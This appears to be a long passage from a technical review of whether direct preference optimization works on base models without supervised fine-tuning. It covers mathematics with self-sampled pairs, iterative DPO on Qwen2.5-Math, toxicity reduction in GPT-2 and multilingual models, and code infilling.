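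A small learning rate is a less convincing explanation here than in the chat experiments. The peak rate was 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000005 for DPO. With batches of 16 and two epochs, 1,000 SFT examples give 125 updates and 10,000 pairs give 1,250, so the DPO-only run took ten times as many updates at a tenth of the rate. With the usual Adam-type optimisers, whose steps scale with the learning rate, both runs could have moved the weights about equally far, but only the SFT run taught the model the format.

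### When pairs can replace worked examples

Unlike in mathematics, DPO without supervised examples can do about as well as SFT when there are only two possible responses, a correct label and an incorrect one. In Feng and Yang's paraphrase experiment, DPO alone reached an accuracy of 89.46%, SFT alone 89.87%, and nine epochs of SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order means little.

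The loss they print has no reference model in it. For a correct label $y_w$ and an incorrect label $y_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(y_w)-\log P(y_l)]\big)$$

The two labels' probabilities add up to 1, so the difference in brackets is the log odds of the correct label. Applying $\sigma$ to log odds gives the probability. At a beta of 1, the loss is therefore $-\log P(y_w)$, which is the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used a beta of 0.2, which changes the size of the updates, but lowering the wrong label's probability still raises the right one's. If their code matches the printed formula, the experiment shows that this task needs no separate supervised stage, but it provides no evidence about using a base model as the reference.

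A third possible response removes that guarantee, as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives a similar case and points out that SFT would rule that case out, because the SFT loss reaches zero only when the chosen response has probability 1. A mathematics question has countless possible responses besides the two in a pair, including bare guesses and lists that never end.

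### What later studies say about the amount

The closest follow-up confirms that some SFT is better than none but doesn't test the smallest amounts. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same four tasks with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they varied the relative price of SFT examples and pairs, they left out the zero-SFT ratio because it "consistently underperforms other ratios". Llama's results on mathematics and summarisation were generally stable across three random seeds.

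Beyond that, the exact share often mattered little. On most tasks, the shares that came within 10% of the best score covered between 55% and 75% of the possible range for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two models Wang and colleagues examined most closely. The differences in score between shares also narrowed once the budget passed 5,000 examples. The share mattered more under a stricter standard, with an even split coming within 5% of the best score in only 20% of cases for helpfulness on Llama, and in 40% for instruction following.

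The smallest nonzero SFT share in the follow-up was 12.5%, so the claim that less than 10% is enough still depends on the original experiment. The follow-up also reused that experiment's mathematics data, including the pairs written by the fine-tuned Llama model. If those pairs are part of the reason DPO alone fails, the follow-up has the same weakness.

Some tasks need much more SFT. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code, starting preference training from checkpoints with different numbers of SFT epochs. More SFT significantly improved the models later trained with DPO. With one epoch of SFT, DPO did worse than ORPO, a method that combines the supervised and preference objectives, but it overtook ORPO as the number of epochs rose. Ren and Sutherland, by contrast, found that longer SFT before DPO made the probabilities of the training responses fall further.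 Both findings can be true, since lower probabilities for those responses don't always mean worse results on a task.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) likewise found that offline DPO alone often failed to surpass a large SFT-trained model, and that DPO needed an SFT start to be effective. *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning, and *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) both assume an SFT start. They call this first stage of training a "cold start", a different use of the term from the problem that Raghavendra and colleagues describe.

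Both studies that varied the SFT share used LoRA and trained for only one or two epochs per stage. DPO alone might do better with full fine-tuning or more epochs, and neither study tested a model above 14 billion parameters. Their DPO runs also used fixed pairs, so they never scored the model's own bare answers. Raghavendra and colleagues note that DeepSeek had improved a base model's reasoning through reinforcement learning without SFT. That method scores the model's own attempts, so it can penalize a bare wrong answer directly.

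## Does it help to sample the preference pairs from the base model itself?

Sampling the preference pairs from the base model itself helps in mathematics. When a program checked the sampled answers, DPO without SFT came fairly close to the results of reinforcement learning. But most of this evidence comes from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already answers questions before any tuning. Sampling may help much less with a base model that rarely answers them.

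### How eight answers become a preference pair

The original DPO procedure samples both responses in a pair from the reference model. When other models wrote the responses, their distribution can differ from the reference model's. SFT can reduce this mismatch by bringing the reference model closer to the data, as in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment. Sampling the pairs from the base model avoids the mismatch if the base model is also the reference.

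Mathematics suits this approach because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. Suppose a museum charges $12 for an adult and half that for a child, and the question is what two adults and three children pay. The right answer is $42. In this invented example, a base model writes eight responses:

| Sample | Response | Final answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worked solution | 42 | Yes |
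| 2 | Worked solution | 42 | Yes |
| 3 | A bare number | 42 | Yes |
| 4 | Charges everyone the adult price | 60 | No |
| 5 | Counts only one child | 30 | No |
| 6 | A bare number | 36 | No |
| 7 | Three more questions about museums | None | No |
| 8 | Repeats one line until the length limit | None | No |

Three right and five wrong responses allow 15 different pairs. Pairing samples 1 and 7 compares an answer with a list of questions, a contrast that datasets of chat responses lack, so DPO on that pair directly favours answering. The pair of samples 1 and 5 is about arithmetic. But the pair of samples 3 and 4 favours a bare number over written steps, because the program checks only the final answer.

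If all eight responses are wrong, there is nothing to mark as chosen, so the question produces no pair and has no effect on training. The same happens if all eight are right. For a model that solves a question with probability $p$, and with independent samples, the chance of getting at least one pair is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

| Chance of a correct answer | Chance that eight samples give a pair |
|---|---|
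| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

The model therefore learns most from questions it sometimes gets right. Drawing more samples helps with hard questions. At a 1% success rate, 64 samples would give a pair 47% of the time. A developer could also give partial credit, for example by ranking a wrong answer in the right format above no answer. That would produce pairs from some questions where every sample is wrong, but the model would learn format from them rather than correctness.

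Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect should also be weaker with the base model's own samples than with chat data, because the model already tends to write such text.

Because these samples come from the reference model, the earlier argument about KL divergence applies, and their average log probability can't rise. The average for the right answers can still rise if the average for the wrong ones falls. If three-eighths of the model's answers are right and their log probability rises by 1 on average, the log probability of the wrong answers must fall by at least 0.6 on average.

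### What changes in later rounds

In iterative DPO, developers sample new answers from the updated model after each round, check them, form new pairs and train again. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an early version whose loss also includes an SFT-like term for the chosen response.

New rounds of sampling can produce pairs from questions that were too hard at first. If training on other questions raises the success rate on a hard one from 1% to 10%, the chance of getting a pair from it rises from 7.7% to 57%. The new samples also contain the model's current mistakes, which may differ from the base model's.

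The preference pairs come from the reference model itself only in the first round, unless developers also update the reference. They usually keep the initial checkpoint as the reference, according to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). So from the second round on, the pairs come from a model that has moved away from the base model used as the reference.

Updating the reference each round would keep the match but weaken the limit on total change. If every round reached its optimum for the same reward $r$, the model after $k$ rounds would be

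$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at a beta of 0.1 would then move the model as far as a single round at 0.033.

More rounds don't always help. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) applies DPO to individual reasoning steps, using a search over several lines of reasoning to decide which steps to prefer. Two rounds of this, starting from the base model LLaMA2-7B without SFT, improved performance by 4% on Bamboogle, a small question-answering benchmark. Once the model did about as well without the search as with it, the search could no longer find much better reasoning to learn from. Further training then made the DPO-only version worse, while a version that began with SFT on its own selected reasoning levelled off.

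### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested iterative DPO on mathematics in their project Online-DPO-R1, which they described in a blog post. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. For each question, they sampled several responses and paired the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. They computed the rewards using fixed rules instead of a learned reward model.

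They compared DPO with PPO and with reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which applies the SFT loss only to the model's own best responses. The project's model card, RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, gives scores on five benchmarks. One of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and Xiong and colleagues left it out of their own study because its results were too noisy. The table also gives the average without it.

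| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five benchmarks | Without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| SFT warm-up only | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| RAFT, no warm-up | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| Iterative DPO, no warm-up | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO, no warm-up | 51.8 | 53.9 |
| SFT warm-up, then iterative DPO | 51.8 | 57.2 |

DPO alone added 16.8 points to the base model's average and did slightly better than the SFT warm-up alone. By contrast, offline DPO on school mathematics with pairs from another model improved a base model little. The two experiments used different base models and benchmarks, so the source of the pairs may not explain the whole difference.

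PPO's lead over DPO depends heavily on AIME. PPO solved 13 of its 30 problems and DPO solved 8, and without that benchmark the lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.9. The warm-up raised DPO's final average score by 4.8 points across all five benchmarks, and by 5.2 without AIME.

RLHFlow reports in the project's GitHub repository that an extra likelihood term for the chosen response did not help DPO, which averaged 46.2 with the term and 47.0 without it. The number of training questions mattered more. In runs labelled as using 7,500 MATH questions, DPO averaged 44.1 and PPO 50.5, so the smaller question set lowered DPO's average more than PPO's.

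Xiong and colleagues later ran the same DPO code on the same base model and compared DPO with more carefully tuned alternatives. One was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same question. They used three of the five benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench) and averaged accuracy over 16 responses per question. The table gives both studies' averages across those three benchmarks.

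| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zhang and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| RAFT | 48.9 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | not tested | 56.3 |

The two DPO scores nearly agree, which makes the gain more credible, but they also make DPO look less competitive. DPO beat RAFT in Zhang and colleagues' five-benchmark average, but its lead came from five problems, two on AIME and three on AMC, another small competition benchmark. On the three benchmarks the studies share, training on the right answers alone did at least as well as DPO in both. GRPO scored 7.5 points higher than DPO, with the largest gap on Minerva Math (45.5 versus 31.2).

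Xiong and colleagues found that questions with only wrong samples can seriously harm the performance of reinforcement-learning methods that train on their own fresh samples. Much of GRPO's advantage over a simpler method came from ignoring these questions. DPO also ignores them when each pair ranks a right answer over a wrong one, so these questions probably don't explain why DPO did worse. The reason may be that DPO uses only two of the samples for each question, though neither study tested this.

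Names and labels can be misleading about which runs skipped SFT. RLHFlow's Qwen2.5-7B-DPO had the SFT warm-up, while the model whose name ends in "Zero" skipped it and started from the base model. Xiong and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for which they report no DPO result. Their table labels its starting score "Base" although the model is instruction-tuned.

### A base model that already answers

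Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model in the sense that Alibaba released it without instruction tuning, but it behaves unusually for one. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when a template described a conversation between a user and an assistant.

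Liu and colleagues note that Alibaba included question-answer data from chat models in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining. They suspect that each question and its answer appeared together as ordinary text, which would train the model to answer questions. They describe such models as "SFT-like" even without a template. The data format is only their hypothesis, but they measured the SFT-like behaviour, so a base model may already have learned to answer questions before any SFT.

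The model is also very sensitive to how the question is presented. Published scores for the same untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 range from 0% to 69%:

| Source and prompt | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, conversation template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.0 |
| Xiong and colleagues, default chat template | 41.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen's mathematics template | 50.6 |
| RLHFlow's model card | 52.4 |
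| Liu and colleagues, four worked examples | 61.6 |
| RLHFlow's code repository | 65.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, no template | 69.0 |

After iterative DPO without SFT, RLHFlow's model scored 76.8, which is 24.4 points above the base model's score on the model card but only 7.8 above its score without a template. Across all five benchmarks, using the score without a template reduces the gain from 16.8 points to 8.8. These comparisons are rough because the evaluations also differ in other ways, but as much as half of the reported improvement may have come from recovering ability that the template suppressed.

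An experiment with reinforcement learning supports this reading. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three prompt formats, which gave it average starting accuracies of 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1%. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached about 40%, so their apparent gains ranged from about 7 to 32 points. With Qwen's template, training on easy school problems alone nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Easy problems are unlikely to have taught the model harder mathematics, so the training probably strengthened its use of abilities it already had.

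Liu and colleagues also measured how often at least one of eight samples was correct, which is necessary for building a self-sampled pair. All the base models they tested produced some correct answers, and the Qwen2.5 models did best. They found that reinforcement learning barely improved the Llama-3.2-3B base model, but helped considerably more after the model was further pretrained on mathematical text. Iterative DPO might depend on pretraining in the same way.

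However, training can succeed even if a base model doesn't answer without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from it, and that model learned to reason through reinforcement learning without SFT. DeepSeek-V3-Base is a far larger model, with 685 billion parameters. It also answered more often with a suitable template, which suggests that a prompt can do some of what SFT would otherwise do.

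### What is left for DPO to teach

Base models seem able to match responses to instructions, even without deliberate instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. The Llama base model did this 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

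Yet these base models rarely gave good answers. They won only 2.4% and 4.7% of comparisons with their instruction-tuned versions. After SFT on about 1,000 responses with the instructions removed, both won about 43%, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base models could match answers to instructions, but they gave all good answers too little probability to generate them often.

Ordinary preference pairs, in which both responses are answers, do little to teach a base model to answer the prompt. Self-sampled pairs can teach this if some samples answer and others don't. Qwen2.5-Math already largely does this, so DPO can mainly make right solutions more likely than wrong ones.

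The remaining change may be small even for older base models. Hewitt and colleagues combined three handwritten rules with Llama-2-7B's predictions, without training the model. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the response, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words or symbols. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model, ten times the base model's rate. Training on self-sampled pairs could produce two of the same changes, but only if the checker penalised responses that run on or repeat themselves. A checker that tests only whether the final number is correct might accept such responses.

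Some kinds of SFT did not help either. After SFT on chess games, Llama-2-7B won 2.1% of comparisons, no better than the base model. So changing what a model writes is not enough by itself to make it answer.

In a Stanford course project, *Role of SFT in RL Tuning of Qwen2.5*, Jia (2025) ran offline DPO on the 0.5-billion-parameter base model using UltraFeedback, with and without SFT on chat data first. This is a small example of training a model on other models' responses instead of its own. The table gives each model's ranking accuracy on test pairs.

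| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 52.55% |
| SFT only | 52.20% |
| DPO only | 46.85% |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.05% |

Jia concludes that SFT helps DPO, and the run with SFT had a lower and steadier training loss. But neither DPO run ranked the test pairs better than the original model did. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 2,000 pairs, which would give each a standard error of about 1.1 points. If so, only the DPO-only score clearly differs from the rest.

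The implementation may explain the poor result. To fit the available hardware, Jia cut each prompt and response to a combined 256 tokens, so long responses lost their endings. Jia also lists numerical problems and possible bugs in the rewritten DPO loss. The project is therefore weak evidence about offline DPO in general. In the one set of sample replies that Jia discusses, the untouched base model gave one of the two best answers, so this small Qwen2.5 model, too, could already respond to a request.

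### Online DPO during pretraining

Sampling from the model can also begin before pretraining ends. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with online DPO, which creates new pairs throughout training. Ordinary documents were split into chunks of 128 tokens, and for each chunk the model wrote 16 continuations of the preceding text. A stronger model scored the continuations, and DPO trained the model to prefer the best continuation to the worst.

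To improve quality, the judge compared every pair of continuations, which takes 120 comparisons for each piece of text. The researchers ran separate versions to improve factual accuracy and safety. In the safety version, they added the document's original continuation to the candidates.

| Goal | Measure | Starting model | Ordinary continued pretraining | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Win rate against the starting model | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
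| Factuality | Average of five datasets | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | Average of five datasets | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

These gains are large for only 2,000 training steps, but part of the quality gain may come from the model learning its judge's preferences, because GPT-OSS-120B both picked the training pairs and judged the final comparison, using the same instructions. Scores on tests without a judge also improved, but by less. The average on eight standard benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, rose from 47.6 to 50.8 in the quality run. In the factuality run, the score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 22.4 to 27.7.

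The judge mattered a lot in the safety experiments. After the model was trained on single samples of its own with the SFT loss and no judge, its output became meaningless sequences, and its win rate on ordinary text fell to 2%. DPO without a judge, which always preferred a stronger model's rewrite to the model's own continuation, raised the safety score only from 76.9 to 77.7. With a judge and 16 samples, the score reached 91.1.

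A rewrite could still be useful when a judge decided whether to prefer it. DPO on pairs of one rewrite and one sample raised the win rate on unsafe text to 87.2%, compared with 77.7% for the 16-sample version. But the 16-sample version did better on ordinary text, at 73.6% compared with 60.0%. Unsafe text may require a change of direction that the base model seldom makes on its own, and a stronger model's rewrite can provide an example.

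Tan and colleagues chose DPO over GRPO because DPO can learn from text that the current model didn't write, including the original documents and rewrites. This matters most early in training, when the model's own samples are poor. At first, the judge chose the original or rewritten text more often than the model's samples, but it chose the samples increasingly often as they improved.

The reported runs from random weights used the SFT loss rather than DPO, training on whichever candidate the judge preferred, with only one sample from the model. The DPO results therefore apply to a model that could already write coherent text. Every continuation also had a fixed length, so the model never had to recognise a request, follow a chat template or decide when to stop.

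## What happens when the task is text completion or less toxic text?

DPO has worked well without SFT when the goal was to make a base model's continuations less toxic. A base model already continues text, so training only has to change which continuations are likely. The tests also cut the text off after a fixed number of tokens, so the model never had to end its output. Tan and colleagues' safety experiments had the same two advantages. But training on chat data made one base model more toxic. DPO also did far worse than SFT at filling gaps in code, where the text must end at an exact point.

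### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, ran DPO directly on GPT-2 medium, with the unmodified model as the reference and beta set to 0.1. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, and GPT-2 generated both continuations in every pair. The chosen continuation came from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each position. The rejected one came from PPLM, a method that shifts a model's internal activations during generation to give its text some attribute, in this case toxicity. The researchers made 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,000.

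These pairs suit a base model unusually well because the two responses in each pair differ mainly in toxicity. A model learns little from DPO about features that both responses share, but here those are the features of ordinary GPT-2 text, which the model already produces.

Greedy decoding probably helps too. It makes the chosen token the most probable one under GPT-2 at the first position where the two continuations differ. Lowering the rejected token's probability there raises the chosen token's probability more than any other token's, through the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe.

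To test the model, the researchers used 1,199 fragments of web text from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored the model's continuations. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.453 | 21.7 |
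| Untouched, with a "toxicity direction" subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors enlarged tenfold | 0.458 | 23.30 |

DPO more than halved toxicity and raised perplexity by about 8%. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the original model generated an obscenity and then repeated the insult. The DPO-trained model generated "work", followed by text about having long been a fan of the person's work.

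The other two rows come from the researchers' study of what had changed inside the model. Each of GPT-2's 24 layers contains a feed-forward block, which adds up the contributions of 4,096 units:

$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_i \phi(k_i\cdot h)\,v_i$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state entering the block and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly unit $i$ responds to the hidden state, and the unit then adds the value vector $v_i$ to that state in proportion to its response. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's hidden states, then looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Several of these vectors made obscenities or insults more likely.

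DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. Many small changes in earlier layers combined to shift the hidden state away from the toxic units' key vectors, which made those units less active. Making seven of the key vectors ten times larger restored the original toxicity without changing perplexity. The model had therefore kept its ability to write toxic text, and DPO had only taught it to activate those units less.

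Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty behind DPO kept the changes to the weights so small. The learning rate of 0.000001 may be enough to explain it, especially as 6,000 pairs in batches of four give only about 1,500 updates. The task needed little change anyway, since subtracting the classifier's direction from the original model's last hidden state achieved most of the same reduction in toxicity without training. There is no reason to expect such a small change to teach a base model to answer questions and then stop.

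### The same pairs on other models and in other languages

The GPT-2 result could have depended on training the model on pairs it had generated itself. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) trained larger models on the same English pairs, so none of them learned from its own text. It tested each model on about 1,000 prompts in 17 languages, sampling 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt.

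The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory.

| Base model | Weights trained | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | All | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.74 → 23.68 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | All | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.56 → 25.38 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | QLoRA | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.07 → 21.59 |
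| Llama 2, 7B | QLoRA | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.31 → 17.01 |
| Llama 3, 8B | QLoRA | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.27 → 19.93 |

Toxicity fell sharply in every model. Li and colleagues also list Aya-23, whose toxicity fell from 56.8% to 23.2%, as a base model, but Cohere released it already instruction-tuned. Li and colleagues think the reductions were smaller in the larger models because QLoRA trained less than 2% of the parameters.

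Self-sampled pairs are therefore not essential for this task, although they appeared to help in mathematics. A likely reason is that every base model already has some internal representation of toxicity, which training can act on regardless of where the pairs come from.

The transfer between languages supports this. In mGPT, Li and colleagues found 36 units, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words and were active on the test prompts. Many of these units promoted words with similar meanings in several languages, and the units responded to toxic prompts in many languages. Lowering their activity directly, without training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English text suppressed the same units. It reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The reduction in each language correlated at 0.73 with how closely mGPT's hidden states for sentences in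 that language matched those for their English translations.

Reducing toxicity also raised perplexity by between 13% and 37% and narrowed the range of words in the Llama models' continuations. A higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent. The models seem to have kept their knowledge, since BLOOM-7.1B's scores on three multilingual benchmarks changed by less than one point.

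A model trained to produce less toxic text can also still continue a toxic prompt instead of refusing it. One English prompt was a threat to kill gay people. After DPO, mGPT gave a milder continuation, which turned the threat into a quotation from a press release in which the speaker promised to "come together and say what we want".

### Why Mistral 7B became more toxic

Thakkar and colleagues (2024) were much less favourable in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, concluding that DPO "fails or overfits when applied over pre-trained models". They tested two base models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-1 7B, and an instruction-tuned version of each, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna. They ran DPO for 700 steps on batches of 16 pairs.

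The pairs came from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with two answers each, and from Anthropic's dialogue data. Both datasets have a harmless part and a helpful part. In the harmless part of BeaverTails, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. In its helpful part, the chosen answer was labelled as better, whether or not it is safe.

The researchers tested toxicity on the 1,000 most severe prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the outputs with a reward model. Higher scores mean less toxic text, since the paper marks the highest scores as best and describes the negative ones as degradation. Before DPO, Mistral 7B scored 1.255 and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 1.273. The table shows the scores after DPO with QLoRA.

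| Model | BeaverTails, harmless | BeaverTails, helpful | Anthropic, harmless | Anthropic, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | −3.701 | −9.375 | 3.199 | 3.234 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.520 | 2.170 | 2.662 | 1.907 |
| LLaMA-1 7B (base) | 3.364 | 2.098 | 2.381 | 1.352 |
| Vicuna (instruction-tuned) | 4.711 | 2.510 | 4.682 | 1.884 |

On the harmless BeaverTails pairs, the two versions of Mistral started at the same level and moved in opposite directions. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that base models are not "strong inherent reward models", meaning they can't represent the reward well enough, especially for a specific goal such as harmlessness.

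That can't describe the start of training, when the implicit reward is zero for every response whichever model is the reference. A weaker form of the explanation could still hold if the reward a base model learns from the pairs generalizes less well to new text. The share of unseen pairs that each model ranks correctly would test this directly, but the study's five benchmarks don't measure it.

The table is hard to reconcile with even this weaker form, because the failure is limited to one base model on one dataset. LLaMA-1, which the paper calls the weaker base model, scored 3.364 after DPO on the pairs that harmed Mistral, compared with only 2.008 after SFT on the same data. Mistral 7B also improved on Anthropic's data. Its score on the harmless part may be misleading, because training damaged the model, lowering its BIG-Bench Hard score from 0.395 to 0.149. But after training on the helpful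 part, it still scored 0.397 on that test, and its toxicity score was 3.234, well above Mistral-7B-Instruct's 1.907.

The chat format of the training data may be a cause. The researchers put every pair into a chat template, but the test prompts are fragments of web text. This mismatch makes the outcome harder to predict, because none of the training pairs show the model how to continue a web page. The GPT-2 study had no such mismatch, since it used plain continuations for both training and testing. But the format can't be the whole cause, because Anthropic's pairs went through the same template and made Mistral less toxic.

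QLoRA explains at most part of this result. With ordinary LoRA, Mistral 7B scored 0.641 on the harmless BeaverTails pairs instead of −3.701, a much smaller drop from its starting score. On the helpful pairs, the two methods scored almost the same, −9.369 and −9.375. Li and colleagues also used QLoRA on three base models, and all three became less toxic.

The learning rate was 0.00005, which is 50 times the rate in the GPT-2 study and 100 times the rate that Tunstall and colleagues used for DPO. LoRA normally allows higher rates than full fine-tuning, and this one worked for the other three models. It may still have been too high for Mistral 7B on these pairs. The researchers describe a search over LoRA's rank and scaling factor, but not over the learning rate.

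Mistral 7B scored −9.375 and −9.369 in the two helpful runs, and −9.419 after training on a mixture of helpful and harmless pairs. Scores this close together suggest that the same breakdown recurred, with the model producing a similar kind of bad text on nearly every prompt. Mistral's MMLU score stayed intact (0.590 before and 0.594 after the helpful pairs), but multiple-choice tests wouldn't reveal such a breakdown. Likelihood displacement could cause it if both answers in each pair lost probability to some other text. Sample outputs and the log probabilities of the chosen answers would show whether this is what happened.

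The paper's labels for its two merged versions of Mistral 7B, made with a method called Slerp, are probably swapped. The merged model labelled SFT resembles the DPO models in both its toxicity score and its chat score, while the one labelled DPO resembles the SFT models. The same reversal appears for Mistral-7B-Instruct. If the labels were correct, the score of −9.115 for the merge of two SFT-trained versions would seem to show that DPO was not to blame at all.

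The study's advice to run SFT before DPO is better supported for chat than for toxicity. After training on the helpful BeaverTails pairs, Mistral 7B won 3.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4 with DPO and 7.1% with SFT, while Mistral-7B-Instruct won 15.3% with DPO and 8.1% with SFT. These results fit the earlier chat experiments.

### A sonnet task with too little data

Continuing a poem should also suit a base model. Feng and Yang trained the smallest GPT-2, a base model with 124 million parameters, to complete Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. But they report DPO on this task only after SFT, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO can do alone. Their DPO-only run was on paraphrase detection, where the model used a newly added layer to choose between two labels and generated no text.

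Even after SFT, DPO did little to improve the sonnets. The preference pairs ranked Shakespeare's own lines above the model's. DPO raised the overlap with the original text by 0.19 points out of 100 with 97 pairs, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs. The standard deviation across random seeds was also 0.28. In a third run, with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, the best checkpoint came before any DPO. With so few poems, these results are weak evidence about whether DPO suits text completion.

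### When the text has to end at an exact point

Chat experiments mix together following a chat template and stopping at the right point, but code infilling separates them. The model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. There is no conversation, but the output must end where the gap ends.

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) built 100,000 pairs for this task. The chosen response was the developer's real code, and the rejected one was a version with a plausible error, such as a call to a method that doesn't exist. They trained models with DPO on the pairs and with SFT on the chosen code alone.

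The starting models, labeled "base" in the paper's tables, are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The comparison shows whether DPO can teach a model to stop when no chat template is involved, but it doesn't test DPO on a base model.

The main measure was exact match, the share of outputs identical to the developer's code apart from spacing. The researchers also rescored each output after cutting it to the same number of lines as the developer's code, to separate errors in where the model stopped from errors in what it wrote. The table gives the 7B model's scores before and after this cut.

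| Benchmark | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu (gaps that invite invented names) | 42.9 → 48.8 | 61.7 → 61.8 | 24.2 → 25.8 |
| SAFIM, API calls | 53.9 → 58.7 | 72.6 → 72.6 | 38.1 → 39.7 |
| HumanEval-Infilling, random spans | 34.6 → 40.2 | 44.9 → 47.2 | 8.7 → 21.3 |
| SAFIM, code blocks (v2) | 13.4 → 37.6 | 32.9 → 32.9 | 22.2 → 30.2 |

Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to its failure to learn where the gap ends. This explains the results on code blocks well, since cutting the output removes about three-quarters of DPO's deficit against SFT, but on Delulu the cut removes only 4%. These figures somewhat understate the effect of writing past the gap, because the cut works by whole lines and leaves extra text on the same line. Even so, DPO must also have made the content worse, because the untrained model did much better than the DPO model on Delulu with or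 without the cut.

DPO's effect on stopping was mixed. On code blocks, cutting the output helped the DPO model much less than the untrained one, which suggests that DPO had reduced the excess text there. On Delulu, cutting helped the DPO model more, raising its character-level similarity to the right answer from 0.36 to 0.62, compared with 0.63 to 0.77 for the untrained model.

The preference pairs may explain both problems. Suppose the chosen code is `client.send(data)` and the rejected code is `client.dispatch(data)`. The shared opening `client.` cancels exactly in the DPO gradient, and the shared `(data)` and end of the output nearly cancel. DPO therefore mainly trains the choice of method name and gives the model little direct training on where to stop.

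Pairs this similar also carry a high risk of likelihood displacement, according to Razin and colleagues' results. If the correct code loses probability along with the incorrect code, exact match falls. ORPO, whose loss includes the SFT term, scored 62.4 on Delulu after training on the same pairs, so the rejected code did no harm when training also directly raised the chosen code's probability.

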